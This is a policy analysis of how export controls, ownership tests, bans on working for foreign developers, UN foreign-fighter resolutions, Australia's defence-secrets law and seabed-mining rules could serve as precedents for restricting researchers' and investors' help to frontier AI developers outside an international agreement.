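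Export controls use a 50% test to extend restrictions from companies on a government list to the companies they own. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that exporters need a licence to supply. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes how some of them avoided the restriction by trading through affiliates under other names. In September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%, directly or through other companies. The US Treasury uses a similar 50% test for companies owned by people on its sanctions list.

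Such a rule would stop a listed developer in N from buying chips through a company it half-owned. Two listed developers that each held 25% of a data-centre company could not buy chips through it either. If the owners are subject to different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if they are the ones on the owner with the smaller stake.

But a test that covers only companies the developer owns does not cover the developer's own shareholders. The holding company in the example owns 30% of the developer, so listing the developer would leave investors in A free to put money into the holding company. The outbound rules can cover such a company through their revenue and spending tests, but an AI agreement that borrowed only the 50% test would lack those tests.

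The Affiliates Rule has been in force only briefly. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027. BIS has given no public reason for the extension beyond the need to continue the stay. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China, in which the United States agreed to suspend the rule and China agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

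The suspension matters for an AI agreement because it shows that a government can trade away an ownership test that exists only in its own regulations. If A's look-through rule cost N's developers a lot of money, N would have reason to offer something valuable for its suspension. A treaty that required every party to keep the rule would make that bargain harder, since A would have to break the treaty to accept it.

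## Bans on working for foreign developers

If A's investors can no longer fund the developer in N, the developer can still try to hire A's researchers. The United States already restricts what its people may do for foreign chip plants and nuclear programmes, and China has done the same for rare-earth processing. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to criminalise the banned work, but the US and Chinese rules deal mostly with industrial work that stays legal at home. They therefore rely on licences, which a person must get before helping and which the government can refuse.

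### The US rule on chip work in China

American export controls apply mainly to goods and technology. They cover machines from the United States and some foreign machines with American parts or designs, but other foreign machines can go to China without an American licence. In October 2022 the US government added restrictions on people (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Under the current version, a US person needs a licence to help supply or maintain certain foreign-made items at Chinese companies' chip plants (*Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). US persons include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, according to *US Drops New Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

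A person needs the licence to approve a shipment, carry out the delivery, or service or repair the equipment. Clerical work, such as arranging transport or preparing financial documents, is exempt. Taking a job at a Chinese plant is not one of the listed acts, but the items covered include software and technical knowledge, so an engineer who passes on production methods might still need a licence. ArentFox Schiff predicted that the rule would make it "very difficult, if not impossible" for US persons to do engineering research for Chinese companies in these fields. The current list is narrower than that, but a cautious engineer could easily reach the same conclusion, since it is hard to know in advance which tasks will count.

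What the American knows matters less as the equipment becomes more sensitive. For most items, she needs a licence only if she knows that they will go to a plant that makes advanced chips. For a narrower group of chip-making items, she needs one even if she doesn't know whether the plant makes advanced chips. For the most sensitive machines, she needs a licence to deliver them whatever their use. An AI rule could similarly require a licence for any technical job at a known frontier developer, and require people to ask questions before joining a less familiar one.

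BIS presumes it will refuse applications involving Chinese companies, though it considers some case by case, for example if an unrestricted item would do the same job. Individual Americans are exempt if they work for a company headquartered in the United States or in one of a group of mostly allied countries, unless the company is majority Chinese-owned. An American working for a Japanese manufacturer therefore needs no licence to repair its machine in a Chinese plant, but would need one to do the same repair as an employee of the plant. The exemption leaves allied governments to control their own companies, and the parties to an AI agreement could adopt a similar arrangement.

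Other paragraphs of the same section are much broader. They require a licence for "any contract, service, or employment" that a person knows may assist foreign work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or military intelligence. Under that wording, even the developer's office manager would need a licence. The United States has used a short list of technical acts for a civilian industry and a near-total ban for weapons. An AI agreement would have to choose between these approaches, and parties that regard frontier work as an extreme danger would probably want the near-total ban.

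### Help for foreign nuclear programmes

The Atomic Energy Act and the US Energy Department's Part 810 regulations on foreign nuclear activities also regulate advice. Americans need the Secretary of Energy's authorisation to take part in producing or developing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) abroad.

Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalised US citizen, was a consultant for the state-owned China General Nuclear Power Company. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison* (2017), he recruited experts in the United States for the company between 1997 and April 2016 and helped to arrange their payments and trips to China. He sought their help with small reactors, fuel assemblies, a detector system for reactor cores, and checks on reactor software.

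The Justice Department (2016) alleged in its indictment that Ho never obtained the authorisation. The charge did not depend on theft or a military purpose. The company wanted to design and make components faster by spending less time and money on research. A frontier developer would hire experienced researchers for much the same reason, since they already know which approaches work.

Ho pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received two years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Conspiracy is an agreement with others to break the law, so the case gives little guidance on what an adviser acting alone must know. Prosecutors also charged the Chinese company, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer, China General Nuclear Power Company and Energy Technology International*, but the sentence announced in 2017 applied only to Ho.

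CNN (2017) called the prosecution rare, and King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case* notes that the government relied on a part of the rules it had never used before. The indictment came nineteen years after the recruitment began. Either few engineers were breaking the rule or the government seldom noticed, and one case is not enough to tell which.

The case also suggests how a state might detect such work. One engineer, Ching Guey, admitted to investigators at the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government-owned electricity company where he worked, that he had supplied sensitive information. The Authority contacted the FBI, and Guey pleaded guilty and cooperated. Consultants who keep a job at home have an employer there who may notice their foreign work. The chief scientist in the earlier example has moved to N and works only for the developer, so A would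 have no home employer to alert it.

### China's rare-earth notice

In October 2025 China's *Ministry of Commerce Announcement No. 62 of 2025* barred Chinese citizens, companies and organisations from giving substantial help, without a licence, to rare-earth mining, processing, magnet-making or recycling abroad. Unlike the nationality clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the ban covers companies as well as people. The notice does not define "substantial", and the ban applies even if the helper did not know what the help was for. By contrast, someone who exports goods, technology or services not on the control list needs a licence only if they know the exports will help such activities.

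The notice also treats some kinds of work as exports of technology. Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* translates the list as including "assistance, teaching, joint research and development, employment or hiring, and consulting". A separate article bans anyone from acting as a go-between or providing financial services for a violation, which would cover a recruiter like Ho.

The ministry suspended the notice on 7 November 2025, 29 days after it took effect, through its *Announcement No. 70 of 2025*. A year later it extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, shows that the extension covers the technology controls. The trade truce between the two countries expires the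 same day, and the governments were negotiating to extend it in late November, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

China suspended its ban after 29 days as part of a trade deal, too soon to show whether it had kept skills in China. A work ban that exists only in national regulations may therefore be as easy to trade away as the Affiliates Rule was. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More* compares the ban to the BIS rules. The United States and China have both claimed the power to license their own people's work for foreign industries, so neither could easily object in principle to an AI treaty that used that power.

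### Whom a nationality ban would cover

AI researchers are unusually mobile. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by MacroPolo, a think tank at the US-based Paulson Institute, found that 42% of top-tier researchers worked outside their country of origin in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019. The first edition (MacroPolo, 2020) put the 2019 figure at 53%, which would make the fall 11 points.

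MacroPolo studied researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated the country of a person's undergraduate degree as their country of origin. This is a rough substitute for nationality, because it counts a Chinese citizen with a first degree from Boston as American and a naturalised American with a first degree from Beijing as Chinese.

In the same data, people with first degrees from American or Chinese universities made up 75% of the top-tier researchers at US institutions in 2022. Graduates of Chinese universities alone made up 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That leaves about 37% with American degrees. If first degrees matched nationality, a US nationality ban alone would cover little more than a third of the leading researchers who could take American methods abroad. If China adopted the same ban,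 the two would cover about three quarters, including Chinese citizens who moved from California to a laboratory in a third country.

Naturalisation makes the American share somewhat larger in practice. Even so, the ban's coverage depends heavily on which countries join. If an agreement left out China or India, many people working in the parties' laboratories could be nationals of non-parties, and no party's nationality ban would cover them after they left.

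Most of these researchers have stayed so far. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at US institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. But one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Even a few departures can matter a lot, and an American ban on nationals would not have stopped anyone who was still a Chinese citizen.

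A non-member with a large research community has less need to recruit abroad. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, studied the researchers named on papers by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Of the 271 whose employers and universities it could trace, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 who had worked or studied in the United States were the most cited group. Foreign experience therefore probably helped, but the company did not depend on it for most of its staff.

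China also keeps more of its graduates than it used to. In the 2019 NeurIPS sample, 37% of researchers with Chinese first degrees worked at Chinese institutions. By 2025 nearly 70% remained in the country, according to Economist figures reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. If China stayed outside an agreement, its leading developers would lose few staff to a ban on members' nationals working for them. The ban would have more effect on a smaller country that had money and chips but few researchers of its own.

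A party might also restrict people who are not its nationals, such as the developer's deputy chief scientist, a citizen of N who learned his methods in A. China's notice applies to everyone in China, including foreigners, and treats it as an export when someone moves controlled technology out of the country by taking a job. Under a similar rule in A, the deputy would need a licence to take A's unpublished training methods to N. The legal basis would be his presence in A when he left, so A would not have to claim authority over a foreigner abroad.

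That rule would be difficult to apply because the engineer takes his knowledge with him mostly as memory, and a court would have to separate the methods that A controls from the general skill of a good engineer. A could make this easier by requiring frontier laboratories to record which staff have access to listed methods, and by telling those people before they resign which jobs need a licence.

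### Which acts an AI ban would have to classify

The American chip rule and the Chinese notice treat several kinds of help differently.

| Act | American chip rule | Chinese rare-earth notice |
|---|---|---|
| Job or consulting contract | Needs a licence if the person approves, delivers or services covered items | Counts as export if it passes on controlled technology; may also count as substantial help |
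| Clerical work | Exempt | No separate exemption |
| Publishing | Published information and fundamental research are exempt | Technology already public and basic research are exempt; other controlled technology needs a licence |
| Open-source code | Published software is exempt | No separate rule |

Drafters could define the ban by listing either tasks or developers. A list of tasks might include designing training methods and keeping the chips running during a large training run. It would not cover sales and support staff, but the developer writes its own job descriptions and could use them to disguise banned work. Compliance with a list of developers is much easier to check. However, if a conglomerate in N had one frontier laboratory, the list might bar A's citizens from working on the conglomerate's shopping website.

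BIS can notify a particular person that an activity needs a licence, first orally if necessary, with written notice within two working days. A could use a similar power when one of its citizens accepts a job that the general rules don't cover.

Remote consulting is harder to measure than a job, because a short call can be valuable. A researcher who tells a foreign developer on a call that a promising method failed at scale may save it months of work and a lot of computing. A threshold based on hours or fees would miss that call. A better test would be whether the adviser disclosed unpublished methods or worked on a particular training run.

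An exemption for publishing would let a developer in N read everything that the parties' researchers publish, while a ban on publishing would put much of computer science under government licence. The parties would also lose if other countries responded in kind. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that authors based in China accounted for 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a New York-based society for computer scientists, published in 2025, double their 2020 share. It also reports that the share of joint publications by Chinese and American researchers is falling. A narrower rule could cover only the methods that frontier laboratories already keep secret and leave most papers alone.

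Open-source code raises the same problem, and a foreign developer can also benefit from work done for someone else. Many American start-ups build on Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. If one of them finds a cheaper way to train the model and publishes the code, Moonshot can use the improvement too. Drafters could exempt code that its author offers to everyone and regulate work that a foreign developer requests or pays for. A developer could still ask for a fix informally, but a volunteer without a contract or access to the developer's systems will usually be less useful than an employee.

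Neither rule has an exemption for safety research. If the developer in N trains its model anyway, A would presumably prefer the model to be safe, and A's citizens might know how to test it for dangerous behaviour. The same knowledge can also help the developer commercially, because a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product. Outside safety staff may also free the developer's own researchers to work on capabilities. A could license testing whose results go to the parties' governments as well as to the developer, and refuse licences for work on training methods. A would need to decide on licences quickly, because testing is much less useful if it starts after the model's release.

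### Objections from individual rights

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to leave any country, including one's own, but allows states to limit it by law where national security makes that necessary. A ban on taking certain jobs is easier to defend than a ban on travel, because the chief scientist could still move to N, teach there or write ordinary software. If A confiscated researchers' passports to enforce the ban, it would lose that defence.

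The right to choose one's work presents a greater difficulty. An American engineer who can't get a licence to work at a Chinese chip plant can do similar work for a company in the United States or an allied country. Parties to an AI agreement would also ban frontier research at home, so their researchers couldn't continue their occupation anywhere without breaking the law or giving up their citizenship.

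Supporters can reply that the Chemical Weapons Convention does the same to nerve agent specialists. The comparison is imperfect because far more people have built legitimate careers in frontier AI, many of whom took the work when governments were encouraging it. Most of their skills would still be useful for smaller AI systems or safety research. The parties could also pay them for a period after a frontier laboratory closed, which would probably cost less than finding and prosecuting researchers who left.

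Free expression is a strong objection to licensing papers and code, but a weaker one to licensing jobs. A researcher who publishes an argument about how to train models takes part in a public discussion, while one who works for a developer under a confidentiality agreement sells a service, even if that service consists largely of words. Advice falls between these cases. The American chip rule avoids some of the conflict with free expression by exempting published information. The Chinese notice has a narrower exemption, which covers basic research, technology that is already public and whatever an ordinary patent application needs. An engineer who published her own controlled industrial process without a licence could therefore face a penalty.

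A nationality ban applies equally to all citizens on paper, so the risk of suspicion by national origin comes mostly from enforcement. Investigators might look first at people with family or language ties to N, who are also more likely to receive job offers from there. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how this kind of suspicion affected Chinese researchers in the United States after 2018. Several prominent prosecutions collapsed, and engineers described customs officials searching the electronic devices of their friends and colleagues. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

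A could reduce this risk by checking everyone who had access to listed methods when they leave a frontier job, wherever they were born. It could also publish how many investigations it opens and how many lead to charges. Investigators would still have discretion, but bias would be easier to detect.

Bias would also undermine the ban. Sheehan and Zhuang list suspicion and visa delays among the pressures on Chinese researchers to leave the United States. If A's rules made foreign-born staff feel unwelcome, some might leave for N before the rules took effect, and non-citizens could leave without breaking a ban that applied only to citizens. A might then lose more people than the number of citizens it kept from leaving.

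### If AI systems do more of the research

A work ban is useful because a developer in N can't easily replace experienced people. It would be less useful if AI systems could write training code, run experiments and interpret the results, because the developer might then need only a few people to direct the systems. Banning junior staff would achieve little in that case but would still restrict their lives.

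A developer in N could also get help from A without hiring anyone, by renting a model from a company in A and using it to improve its training methods. The model would do much of a consultant's work, but a ban that covered only individuals would not apply. China's notice is a better precedent here, because its ban on substantial help also applies to companies. A could forbid its AI companies to provide research services to frontier developers in non-member states, and require them to check who their largest customers are. These rules would not stop a developer in N from using a capable model that a company in A had already published for anyone to download.

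Senior researchers might stay valuable for longer. Someone still has to decide which experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, and a person who remembers which expensive experiments failed can save the developer from repeating them. If a few such people came to make most of the human contribution to frontier work, a ban limited to them would cost less to administer and interfere with fewer careers. Each person's decision to stay or leave would also matter more, since N would need to persuade only a few people to leave.

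## Foreign fighter obligations as a precedent

The American and Chinese rules on skilled work each bind one country's people, and either government can suspend its own rule. In 2014 the UN Security Council instead ordered every state to punish people who went abroad to join terrorist groups. A home state could not arrest a recruit once he had arrived, and a party to an AI agreement would have the same problem with a researcher who had moved to N.

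### Enlistment laws and the mercenary convention

States restricted their citizens' service in foreign wars long before 2014. Under Britain's Foreign Enlistment Act of 1870, a British subject commits a crime, at home or abroad, by joining without a licence the forces of a state at war with a country that is at peace with Britain. The Act also forbids anyone in Britain, whatever their nationality, to recruit for such forces. Prosecutors have hardly ever used it against volunteers. American neutrality law punishes enlistment only on American soil, so a citizen who crosses the border before signing up does not break it.

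In 1989 the UN General Assembly adopted the *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries*, which requires its parties to punish mercenaries and those who recruit, use, finance or train them. It took almost twelve years to come into force. The treaty's official UN status page lists 37 parties in English and 38 in French. None of the Security Council's five permanent members has joined, and nine of the 17 signatories on the English list, including Germany and Poland, have not ratified.

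The convention's definition of a mercenary is hard to apply. A recruit must be fighting essentially for private gain and must have been promised pay well above what local soldiers of similar rank receive. Cuba objected to the pay test when it joined, arguing that any material reward should be enough. The definition also excludes members of a warring state's own armed forces, so a government can keep foreigners from counting as mercenaries by enlisting them.

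Colombia has had trouble with these categories. Infobae's *La ONU alertó por aumento de mercenarios colombianos* (2026) reports that President Gustavo Petro signed a law approving the convention in March 2026, and that the Constitutional Court still had to review the law. UN experts estimated that more than 10,000 Colombians might be serving in military and security operations abroad, but lacked the information to distinguish volunteers and legal contractors from mercenaries. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that one of the experts said Colombians who work under Ukraine's defence ministry have legal contracts.

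Many of the recruits are veterans with pensions of about two million pesos a month, roughly $500, who receive foreign offers of $2,000 to $6,000. If an AI agreement closed the frontier laboratories at home, the best-paid work for their researchers might also be abroad. Copying the mercenary definition would not stop them from taking it, because a developer in N could pay its foreign and local staff the same.

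### What Resolution 2178 requires

The Security Council adopted Resolution 2178 unanimously on 24 September 2014. At the meeting, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon cited an estimate that more than 13,000 foreign fighters from over 80 countries had joined Islamic State (ISIL) and the Nusra Front because of the war in Syria.

The text, which the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Condemning Violent Extremism* (2014) reproduces, concerns people who travel to a state other than their state of residence or nationality for a terrorist purpose. That purpose can be to commit, plan, prepare or take part in terrorist acts, or to give or receive training. Every state must have serious criminal offences that cover three kinds of conduct:

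- **Travel.** The offence must cover the state's own nationals who travel or try to travel for such a purpose, and anyone else who does so from its territory.
- **Money.** It must cover nationals, and anyone on the territory, who provide or collect funds meant to pay for such travel, or who know that the funds will do so.
- **Organisation.** It must cover nationals, and anyone on the territory, who wilfully organise or assist the travel, including by recruiting.

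Resolution 2178 is clearer about acts abroad than Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, because it names nationals in all three of its offences. It also covers foreign residents who leave from the state's territory, whom the nationality clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not cover.

Because an attempt to travel is a crime, police can arrest a suspect at the airport. If a state has credible information that someone is travelling for a terrorist purpose, it must also refuse that person entry and transit, unless the person is its own national or permanent resident. The resolution is weaker on passenger data, because the Council "decides" that states shall create the offences but only "calls upon" them to make airlines supply passenger information in advance.

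The definition does not cover people who go to their own country to fight. It excludes a dual French and Syrian national who goes to Syria, because Syria is one of his states of nationality. The Council addressed this only in the preamble, where it urged states to take appropriate action under their existing obligations. The same wording would be a serious defect in an AI agreement, because it would leave out a Chinese researcher who moved from a laboratory in California to one in Beijing, and the deputy chief scientist in N, who returned to his own country after ten years in A.

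### What Resolution 2396 added

By December 2017 the Council was more worried about fighters returning home or moving to other countries. Resolution 2396, which it adopted unanimously on 21 December, turned the request for passenger data into a duty. The text in the United Nations' *Security Council Urges Strengthening of Measures to Counter Threats* (2017) requires every state to:

1. make airlines provide advance passenger information, the identity details that they collect before a flight;
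2. develop the ability to collect and analyse passenger name records, the booking data that can reveal routes, contacts and means of payment;
3. keep watch lists of known and suspected terrorists for use at borders;
4. collect biometric data, such as fingerprints or photographs, to identify them.

The UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017) records the American delegate stressing that "all countries, not just a few" would now develop these abilities. Egypt had wanted to tie the duty to identify travellers to adequate funding, and to require states to give Interpol information on suspects. Sharing stayed mostly voluntary. A state must now have a watch list, but the Council only encourages it to share the list with others.

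### Why the resolutions bound every state

A treaty binds only the states that join it. But all UN members have agreed in advance to carry out the decisions the Security Council makes under Chapter VII of the UN Charter in response to threats to international peace. Resolution 2178 therefore bound every member on the day of the vote, including states that might never have signed a treaty with the same content.

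Some treaties, such as the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, do reach nearly every country. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 191 parties to that convention as of the end of April 2026. But reaching that number took decades, and the mercenary convention has never had nearly as many parties.

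Each government still had to pass its own law, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. More than three years after Resolution 2178, the Council was urging states to "fully implement" it, so some had probably not finished. Uruguay's delegate said that some countries might not get enough help because other countries did not treat them as priorities.

### Returning fighters and the shortage of evidence

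When the Council adopted Resolution 2396, France's delegate said that about 700 French residents were in Syria or Iraq and that over 220 had returned. Sweden's delegate said that about 300 Swedish citizens had gone to fight abroad. If the two French groups do not overlap, and excluding those who had died, about a quarter of the French travellers had come back within reach of French courts, while the rest remained out of reach.

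These counts of travellers cannot show whether Resolution 2178 kept anyone at home, because ISIL lost most of its territory over the same period, which gave people less reason to join it.

Prosecutors also had trouble building cases against fighters who returned. The Council acknowledged in 2017 that states struggled to obtain admissible evidence, physical or digital, from conflict zones. A court may know that the accused spent a year in Syria and still have no witness to what he did there. The Council asked states to share evidence and encouraged them to work with technology companies that might hold digital records.

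Some states created offences that do not require proof of a terrorist purpose. Since 2014 Australia has been able to declare an area where a listed terrorist organisation is fighting, and an Australian who enters or remains there can commit a crime. The accused can point to a legitimate reason in their defence, such as humanitarian aid or journalism. Britain adopted a similar offence in 2019.

An AI agreement could use this method by listing developers instead of areas and making it an offence to take any job with a listed developer without a licence. Then A would not have to prove how much computation a training run in N used, or which part of the run the accused had worked on.

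Other states took away citizenship, as Britain did in 2019 to Shamima Begum, who had left London at fifteen to join ISIL. A government can do this without a criminal trial, which is attractive when evidence is weak. For an AI agreement it would be self-defeating, because nationality is A's legal ground for regulating its chief scientist in N. If A took away her citizenship, a ban covering its nationals would no longer apply to her, and she could carry on with the work.

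### Objections and the case for the duties

The Security Council never defined terrorism in Resolution 2178, so each state applies its own definition, and a fighter whom one government calls a rebel can be a terrorist to another. At the 2014 meeting, Syria's delegate criticised governments that had supported armed groups in his country and said there were no good or bad terrorists. A ban on frontier AI work would leave less room for such disagreement, since drafters can define the training runs it covers by the amount of computation they use.

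Critics also object that the travel offence punishes preparation. Someone can commit it at an airport, before any violence, and be convicted based on what a court thinks he intended. Defenders reply that his departure may be the state's last chance to arrest him. That argument is strong when the feared act is mass murder, but weaker for a researcher with a job offer, because A could wait until she had started work and lose much less than it would by waiting for an attack.

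Humanitarian organisations have reason to worry about the offence of organising travel. A charity that sends doctors into territory held by a terrorist group does not share the group's purpose, but a government could draft its law more broadly than the resolution and so cover the charity. Paragraph 6, which lists the offences, has no humanitarian exception. The Charity & Security Network, a group of non-profit organisations, stresses that the measures must comply with human rights and humanitarian law and that law enforcement alone is not enough.

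Resolution 2396 also drew a privacy objection from Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, which described it as mandating worldwide surveillance and profiling of air travel. The resolution prohibits discriminatory profiling and requires states to respect human rights when they use the data they collect. But whether a government obeys those limits depends mostly on its own courts and regulators, and even governments with weak courts must collect the data.

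### Applying the duties to frontier work

The table sets each duty beside a possible equivalent for frontier work and gives the main gap in the copy.

| Duty on foreign fighters | Equivalent in an AI agreement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Punish travel for a terrorist purpose | Punish leaving to join a frontier developer in a non-member state | People returning to their own country, and people who already live there |
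| Punish funding of the travel | Punish paying a researcher's moving costs | The developer can pay from N |
| Punish recruiting and organising | Punish recruiters who are A's nationals or work in A | Foreign recruiters who write from N |
| Refuse entry and transit | Parties refuse transit to known recruits | Direct flights to N, or routes through other non-members |
| Passenger data and watch lists | Track travel by people who know listed methods | A business trip looks the same as a move |

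The rule on recruiters would carry over best, because recruiters are relatively easy to catch. They have to approach many people, some of whom may report them, and they often live among those people. Szuhsiung Ho, an engineer, spent years in the United States recruiting American experts for a Chinese nuclear company. Recruiters who work online are harder to catch. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports that recruiters often reached Colombians through deceptive online platforms and social media.

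The rule on travel would transfer least well, because it depends on the traveller's purpose. Few people had an ordinary reason to visit ISIL's territory, but many engineers would fly to N for conferences, holidays or family. Passenger data would flag many innocent travellers, and holding them at the airport would interfere with their right to leave. A would do better to criminalise the job rather than the journey.

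A ban on the job would also cover remote work, which hardly arises for fighters because they have to be present. A researcher can review a developer's training code from her home in A or from a third country, and an offence modelled on Resolution 2178 would not cover her in either place.

Unlike ISIL, a developer in N is a registered company that pays tax, offers contracts and may publish papers under its researchers' names. This makes some evidence easier to find than it was for ISIL, at least until the developer starts to hide its foreign staff. It also makes the offence harder to explain to a jury, because the accused worked openly and her colleagues from N do the same work legally.

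Syria and Iraq wanted ISIL's foreign recruits gone, whereas N would want the researchers to stay. It could give them visas, refuse to share information about them, and warn them before A's investigators arrived. Resolution 2178 also required states along the route to a conflict zone to refuse fighters transit, but an AI agreement could require this only of its parties.

The largest difference is that every Council member in 2014 already condemned terrorism. The resolution calls terrorist acts "criminal and unjustifiable regardless of their motivations", and governments that disagreed about particular groups could still vote for that sentence. There is no similar agreement about training a large model, which many governments see as ordinary industrial policy. If the Council did agree on it, states outside the treaty would be bound too, and no one could avoid the rules by moving to one. An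 agreement among only some states could include the same three offences, but it could not require nearly every state to adopt them, as the Council did.

### Australia's law on former defence staff

Australia has a law that covers work for lawful foreign employers and does not depend on countries agreeing to condemn them. In late 2022 its government grew concerned that former military pilots from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States were training China's armed forces. Defence Minister Richard Marles ordered an inquiry, which recommended stronger legislation, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets* (2024).

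Australia's *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets) Act 2024* created two offences, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison. Former defence staff need a permit to do any work for a foreign military or government body. Other Australian citizens and permanent residents need one to train such a body in military tactics or in the use of controlled military technology. Both offences apply to Australians abroad and cover unpaid work.

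A court can convict former staff for the work itself, without proof that they passed on a secret. If an AI law followed the same pattern, courts would not have to separate controlled methods from an engineer's general skill.

The law covers every foreign country unless the minister exempts it. The Australian Government's *Defence (Non-relevant foreign country) Determination 2024* (2024) exempts Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. American investment rules, by contrast, restrict only the countries on a list. The Australian default, with the parties as the exempt countries, would be safer for an AI agreement because a developer could not escape by moving to a country that nobody had thought to list.

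The minister must refuse a permit if he reasonably believes that the work would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. He must consider what the applicant did in the defence force or department, what information she saw, and whom she would work for. She gets at least 14 days to respond to a proposed refusal and can ask a tribunal to review the decision. The minister may withhold reasons on security grounds. A permit lasts up to three years.

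The restriction on former staff also expires. The Australian Department of Defence sets a period for each former role, after which the knowledge gained in it should have lost enough value to be a low risk. If the period is one year, someone who left two years ago needs no permit for ordinary work, although the ban on military training still applies. In AI, an engineer's knowledge of a training method may lose value quickly as other developers find or publish it. A party could therefore set short periods for most staff and longer ones for the few who know a laboratory's research plans. But time limits make sense only if the aim is to protect unpublished methods. Parties that believe nobody should do frontier work at all have no reason to let a citizen help with it after two years.

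If the Act covered only people who sign contracts directly with a foreign government, they could avoid it by working through an intermediary. According to the blog of Military Shop, an Australian retailer, the department's chief security officer, Peter West, gave the example of a former staff member working at Boeing. If India's government hired Boeing for flight training, she would be covered because India would be the final beneficiary. An AI law would likewise need to cover researchers who advise N's developer through a consulting firm in a third country.

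The definition of a government body would need more change. It includes companies that a foreign government controls, through majority ownership or less formally, only if they also receive special rights or benefits because of that control. A private developer in N with no such ties would fall outside it. To cover such a developer, drafters would have to define the employer by what it builds instead of who owns it.

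The Act's offences took effect three months after the rest of the law, and someone who already had a foreign job could apply in that time and keep working until the minister decided. An AI agreement could give the chief scientist in N the same choice. She would have to tell A where she worked to keep working legally, and A would learn something about the developer from her application.

The department says the law is not meant to stop former staff from seeking jobs overseas. In *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets legislation* (West, 2024), the official acknowledged that the law would also affect universities and industry, and described weekly briefings for companies. The PJCIS (2024), the parliamentary committee that examined the bill, wanted the government to consider whether the rules for former intelligence officers also needed strengthening. Its chairman, Peter Khalil, argued that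 the law would give allies more confidence in Australia's handling of sensitive military information. If parties to an AI agreement shared research on safety or verification, they would have a similar reason to want each other to have such laws.

The Australian Department of Defence has since asked for comments on changing which former staff the Act covers, according to its *SAMS consultation paper*. An independent review must follow, but not before May 2029. Frontier AI changes too fast to wait five years, so an AI version of the Act should require yearly figures on applications, refusals and prosecutions.

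## Deep-seabed mining under a non-member's licence

Members of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea have agreed to control mining of the international seabed together, but the United States, which never joined, is considering issuing its own licence to a company whose parent and sister companies are in member states. These members face a harder case than Australia does with former officers, whom it can refuse a permit whether or not their future employer is acting lawfully.

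The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, wants to mine polymetallic nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. These lumps on the ocean floor are rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, anyone mining there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, a body in Jamaica through which the convention's members manage the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The company holds two exploration contracts from the Authority through subsidiaries, but in April 2025 its American subsidiary applied to the US government for permission instead.

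### What the convention requires of its members

Article 137 bars every state, person and company from appropriating any part of the international seabed, or from acquiring its minerals outside the convention's rules. Members must not recognise such claims. A company that collected nodules under an American licence could claim to own them under American law, but a court in a member state could reject that claim. Members can therefore act against buyers at their own ports and refineries, even without authority over the miner.

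An AI agreement could include a similar rule that the parties would not buy services based on models trained above the limit. This would be harder to enforce than a ban on nodules, which have to be unloaded at a port, because a developer can sell a model's output over the internet.

Article 153 puts exploration and mining under the Authority's control. A private company can take part only if a member state sponsors it, and the company must be linked to that state by nationality or control. Members must also help the Authority by taking "all measures necessary" to make companies comply.

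Article 139 makes members responsible for ensuring that their nationals follow these rules on the international seabed. It also covers companies that a member or its nationals "effectively" control. This is broader than the nationality clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers only people, but Article 139 does not require criminal penalties.

In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted the sponsoring state's duty as one of due diligence. The state must pass suitable laws and supervise the company, but it is not liable merely because the company broke the rules. The chamber generally held rich and poor states to the same standard, partly to stop companies from seeking out sponsors with lax supervision.

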